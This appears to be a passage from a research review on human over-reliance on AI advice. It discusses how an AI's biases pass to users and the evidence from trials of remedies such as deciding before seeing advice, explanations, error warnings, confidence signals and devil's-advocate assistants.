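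Later tests support the result. *Just the facts* randomly gave 1,297 people one of eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the method to conspiracy theories deeply rooted in prejudice. Several of the original researchers took part in this later work, so replications by unconnected groups would be more convincing.

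These dialogues changed what people believed without necessarily reducing the bias in their reasoning. Someone who drops a false theory because a chatbot sounds authoritative has become more accurate by deferring to it. The outcome was good because the chatbot's claims were accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots that argued for wrong answers were persuasive too.

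### Conditions that decide the direction

Whether advice reduces a bias depends first on whether the AI shares it. If w is the weight of advice, then on average:

Final bias = (1 − w) × person's bias + w × AI's bias

Suppose a buyer tends to overvalue flats by £20,000 and moves halfway towards an AI's valuations.

| AI's average error | Buyer's average error after advice |
|---|---|
| £5,000 too high | £12,500 too high |
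| £20,000 too high | £20,000 too high |
| £40,000 too high | £30,000 too high |

A user's bias shrinks if the AI's error is smaller than their own, and grows if the AI's error is larger and in the same direction. The chest-pain trial shows how easily the effect can change. At first, 62% of the doctors wrongly chose an urgent stress test over the emergency department. GPT-4's prepared advice corrected this, but when the researchers repeated their prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the doctors' mistake.

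The effect also depends on whether the AI challenges the user or agrees. A chatbot that repeats the buyer's own valuation leaves her error at £20,000, but she may feel surer of it and stop looking for a second opinion. The evidence here is fairly direct, because Rathje and colleagues compared agreeable chatbots with ones that disagreed. But a challenge improves accuracy only if the AI is right, since the skills it uses to correct a false belief can also be used to undermine a true one.

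The evidence is weakest on whether being able to check the answer helps users. People in the number puzzle depended on the chatbot for every example, so they had little chance to notice that its selection was skewed. People in the tissue experiments could check each answer by looking at the sample, yet many still followed the AI. The intensive care doctors in the simulated ward, who had chosen their own doses first, stopped most of the unsafe recommendations. Being able to check may help mainly when people have already worked out their own answer to compare with the advice. Practising alone on other tissue samples did not give the same protection.

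These conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. The chatbot in the conspiracy dialogues both disagreed with people and made claims that were almost all true. The experiments with tissue samples and faces used AIs that had a built-in bias and that people could not argue with. An assistant that forecasts carefully, like one of the two in the forecasting experiment, might reduce a user's bias on one question and confirm it on the next, depending on whether it shares the user's error.

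## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

A trial of a way to reduce over-reliance has to measure how often people accept right AI advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice. A remedy that made people ignore all AI advice would stop them from accepting wrong advice, but they would also lose the benefit of the right advice.

Suppose people get 60% of questions right alone, 90% with right advice from an AI and 30% with wrong advice. If a remedy makes them ignore a random half of the advice, they get 75% right with right advice and 45% with wrong advice. They follow fewer wrong answers but are no better at recognising them. Their overall accuracy rises only if the AI is wrong more than half the time, and then they would do better still without it. If a remedy makes people more selective, their score with wrong advice should rise much more than their score with right advice falls.

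| Remedy | Shortcut it targets | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Extra time, and clinging to a wrong first answer |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Accepting a polished text without examining it | Extra effort |
| Explanations | Accepting an answer because checking it is too much work | More to read, and mistaking an explanation for proof |
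| Warnings | Assuming that machines are exact | Rejecting good advice |
| Confidence signals | Giving all advice the same scrutiny | Trusting a misleading signal |
| An AI that analyses or objects | Adopting a ready-made answer | Losing the benefit of right answers |

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or "diagnostic time-outs" to slow down their decisions. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before continuing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rarely examine each recommendation.

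The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a substitute. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its recommendation and explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, people had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The bottom row can be calculated from the other two.

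| Meals | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong AI recommendations that people followed from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, accuracy moved 46% of the way back to the level of people without AI, compared with about 16% on the other meals. Forcing therefore seems to have made people more selective as well as less trusting. They still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong.

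Overall accuracy hardly changed, because a small loss on the many meals with right advice offset a large gain on the few with wrong advice. At these rates, forcing helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 ÷ 24). If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss on right advice is uncertain, though, and could be close to zero.

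Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people disliked the designs that worked best, but the evidence for it is mostly a correlation. People who liked and trusted the system did worse when it was wrong, which would happen under any design if trusting people follow more advice. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use it again did not differ significantly between designs.

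The experiment also raised a concern about fairness, since people who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, they got both the ingredient and the substitute right 11% of the time, up from 2%, while everyone else went from 3% to 6%. But when only the ingredient was counted, the two groups improved about as much as each other (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first is better than waiting. Yan (2026) tested deciding first on its own in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. The study involved 240 trainee teachers in China, 218 of whom were in the main analysis. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely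 spoke but took notes and finished her work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that her silence showed a lack of engagement.

GPT-4 drafted the advice in December 2025, and Yan edited it so that half was misleading. Seven experts had agreed on the best answers.

| Advice | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% right | 37.3% right |
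| Good | 65.2% right | 66.2% right |

The reported odds ratios imply that trainees without AI got about 51% right. Deciding first therefore removed the harm from misleading advice and kept nearly all the help from good advice. However, after adjustment for trainees' earlier scores, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 points in accuracy on good advice to a gain of about 3.

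Deciding before seeing the advice doesn't seem to have taken longer. Trainees who saw the advice first spent slightly more time, though they also had an extra prompt to reread the scenario. Two weeks later, the trainees could choose to answer new questions without AI. Among the 192 whose answers Yan analysed, the groups did not differ significantly.

### When the AI is rarely wrong

The advice in Yan's study was wrong half the time, so a remedy had many errors to prevent. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used the face-recognition model Facenet, which was right 92.5% of the time. People had its verdicts to help them judge whether two photographs showed the same man.

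In one experiment, 80 people saw the verdict automatically on half the pairs and had to request it on the others. They requested it on 26.5% of those pairs and followed requested verdicts more readily than automatic ones, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

In another experiment, 86 people judged some pairs while seeing the verdict. For the other pairs, they decided first, saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and could then change that answer.

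| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Final answers wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Final answers wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The second experiment suggests the opposite, since people made better use of the AI's correct verdicts and their final answers also matched more of its wrong ones. On 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake unaided. In those cases they saw no verdict and had no chance to reconsider.

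When the AI did contradict them, people used its verdict well. They switched to its verdict 59% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 84% of the time when they were right. These rates sum to 143%, compared with 107% for the doctors who judged videos of the gullet. There was also little over-reliance to reduce. On the pairs the AI got wrong, people were right about 72% of the time when they could see its verdict and 74% of the time in their unaided first answers. These percentages are rough because the AI was wrong on only three of each person's 40 pairs under each arrangement.

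### Questions about an AI's plan

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is harder when that answer is a long document, because few people will write their own report before reading the AI's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried asking questions instead. In summer 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

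Before giving their final feedback, some people had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked a button.

People who considered the plan's assumptions missed planted errors significantly less often than people who considered what might fail. But their miss rate did not differ significantly from the control group's, so these results don't show that considering assumptions reduced over-reliance.

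In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and the person, the question about assumptions appeared to more than halve the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group. In the same analysis, people did better on tasks with errors, although the raw figures show them doing worse. An accidental swap of accurate and inaccurate feedback in the analysis would explain both contradictions. The question would then have helped, but confirming this would require rechecking the data.

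Ghosh and colleagues measured few drawbacks to the questions. Participants reported similar workloads in all four groups, and the questions did not make them significantly more likely to reject error-free drafts. Participants rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one, but answering both did not make their feedback significantly more accurate. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the question about failure interrupted their thinking.

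### Explanations that make checking easier

Early results on explanations, which should help people see where an AI went wrong, were discouraging. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found in three tasks that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, which suggests higher trust rather than better judgement.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that the results vary because people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the effort of doing the task. When the experimenters made the task harder, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's answer. Making the explanations harder to understand increased over-reliance. People also gave up money to work with an AI whose explanations were easier to follow.

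This fits the rule for when checking is worthwhile. If the assistant in the earlier example quoted the traveller's ticket conditions and so cut the cost of her effort from £3 to £1, checking would be worthwhile at error rates above about 1.7% instead of 5%. General reasons about railway tickets would give her more to read without helping her check the answer.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for presenting GPT-4's help to doctors. In the trial, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, with or without that help. Some saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, some saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and some saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation was correct.

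| Format | GPT-4 right | Doctors followed it when right | Doctors followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses (first on the list) | 65% | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

Doctors who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors spotting more of GPT-4's errors, but their figures support that only for the comparison with the list. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, no fewer than those who saw only a diagnosis.

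Some of the 7.2-point advantage probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason in steps, instead of 15. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it had no significant advantage when the researchers used only cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every format. The reasoning also gave doctors more to read, about 189 words per case instead of 63.

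The list's poor result was surprising because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. That would be a form of the crowding out described under availability. But GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, so the list may have done worse because its errors were harder to spot.

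### Warnings about errors

A warning is very easy to add. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the tissue samples from their earlier work. The simulated AI again mislabelled 10 of 60 samples, all with the same mix of colours. The table shows how often people misclassified that kind of sample, first with the AI and then after the experimenters switched it off.

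| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of them are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
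| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. In their first experiment, people who read the error rate did better than people who read neither figure, at least in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. But they did not do significantly better than people who read the accuracy rate, so it is unproven that one wording works better than the other.

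The general warning worked in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, people who had read the warning no longer differed significantly from people who had never had AI, while people who had used the AI without a warning still did. This suggests that the warning gave some protection, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

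Warnings may help by prompting people to look at the sample rather than by correcting their view of the AI. In the first experiment, people who read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, the closest of any group to the true 17%, yet they made the most errors.

The task also can't show whether warnings make people reject useful advice. It was so easy that people hardly needed the AI, and every group classified most of the other samples almost perfectly. On a harder task, people who distrusted the AI might reject correct answers they couldn't have found alone.

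### Traffic lights for doctors

Unlike a general warning, a signal for each case can tell people which answers to examine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), tested the two together. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors.

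The intervention told doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, to set their expectations. It also showed them a percentage rating and a red, amber or green light for each case to direct their attention, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Doctors who received the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. If all of it came from the three cases with wrong advice, the gain on those would be about 15 points. But a gain of 25 points on wrong advice and a loss of 10 on right advice would give almost the same average, so the overall score can't show whether doctors also rejected more good advice.

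The lights also gave doctors new evidence, in effect a second opinion from three other models, so a doctor could score higher just by following them, without thinking any harder. That is still useful if the lights are accurate, but in the logic-puzzle experiment, confidence labels helped people much less when the labels were misleading.

The lights may look more effective here than they would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors and other models had no particular reason to share them. Several models may make the same real error, and a wrong answer would then get a green light. A trial using ChatGPT's own mistakes would test this, especially if some doctors saw only the benchmark figure and others only the lights.

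### An AI that analyses or objects

An AI can also help without recommending an answer. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI that helped 140 people sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered first, then received help and gave a final answer. As a recommender, the AI named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted evidence against whatever the person had chosen, even when it had predicted the same category.

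Working alone, people in a pilot study got about 80% of the items right. The experimenters used one AI that was right on 90% of the items and another right on 65%, and told participants which accuracy to expect.

With the weaker AI, the devil's advocate and the analyser produced less over-reliance than the recommender. But the devil's advocate also increased under-reliance, and people's final answers were less accurate with it than with the analyser. With the stronger AI, the recommender gave the best final accuracy, and both alternatives made people miss more of the AI's right answers. Over-reliance on the stronger AI is hard to judge, because it was wrong on only two of the 20 items.

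The devil's advocate therefore seems to have lowered reliance more than it improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. If people's first answers were right 80% of the time, about 80% of the objections were to correct answers. An objection that appears regardless of what the AI predicts is also weak evidence that the person is wrong.

An AI that speaks up only when it disagrees gives people more information. The face-matching experiment used this design, and the AI was right in about 64% of the disagreements. People switched their answers in 44% of them and did slightly better than if they had copied every AI verdict. The system would also have needed to ask for a second look at some pairs on which people and the AI agreed, to catch the mistakes they shared.
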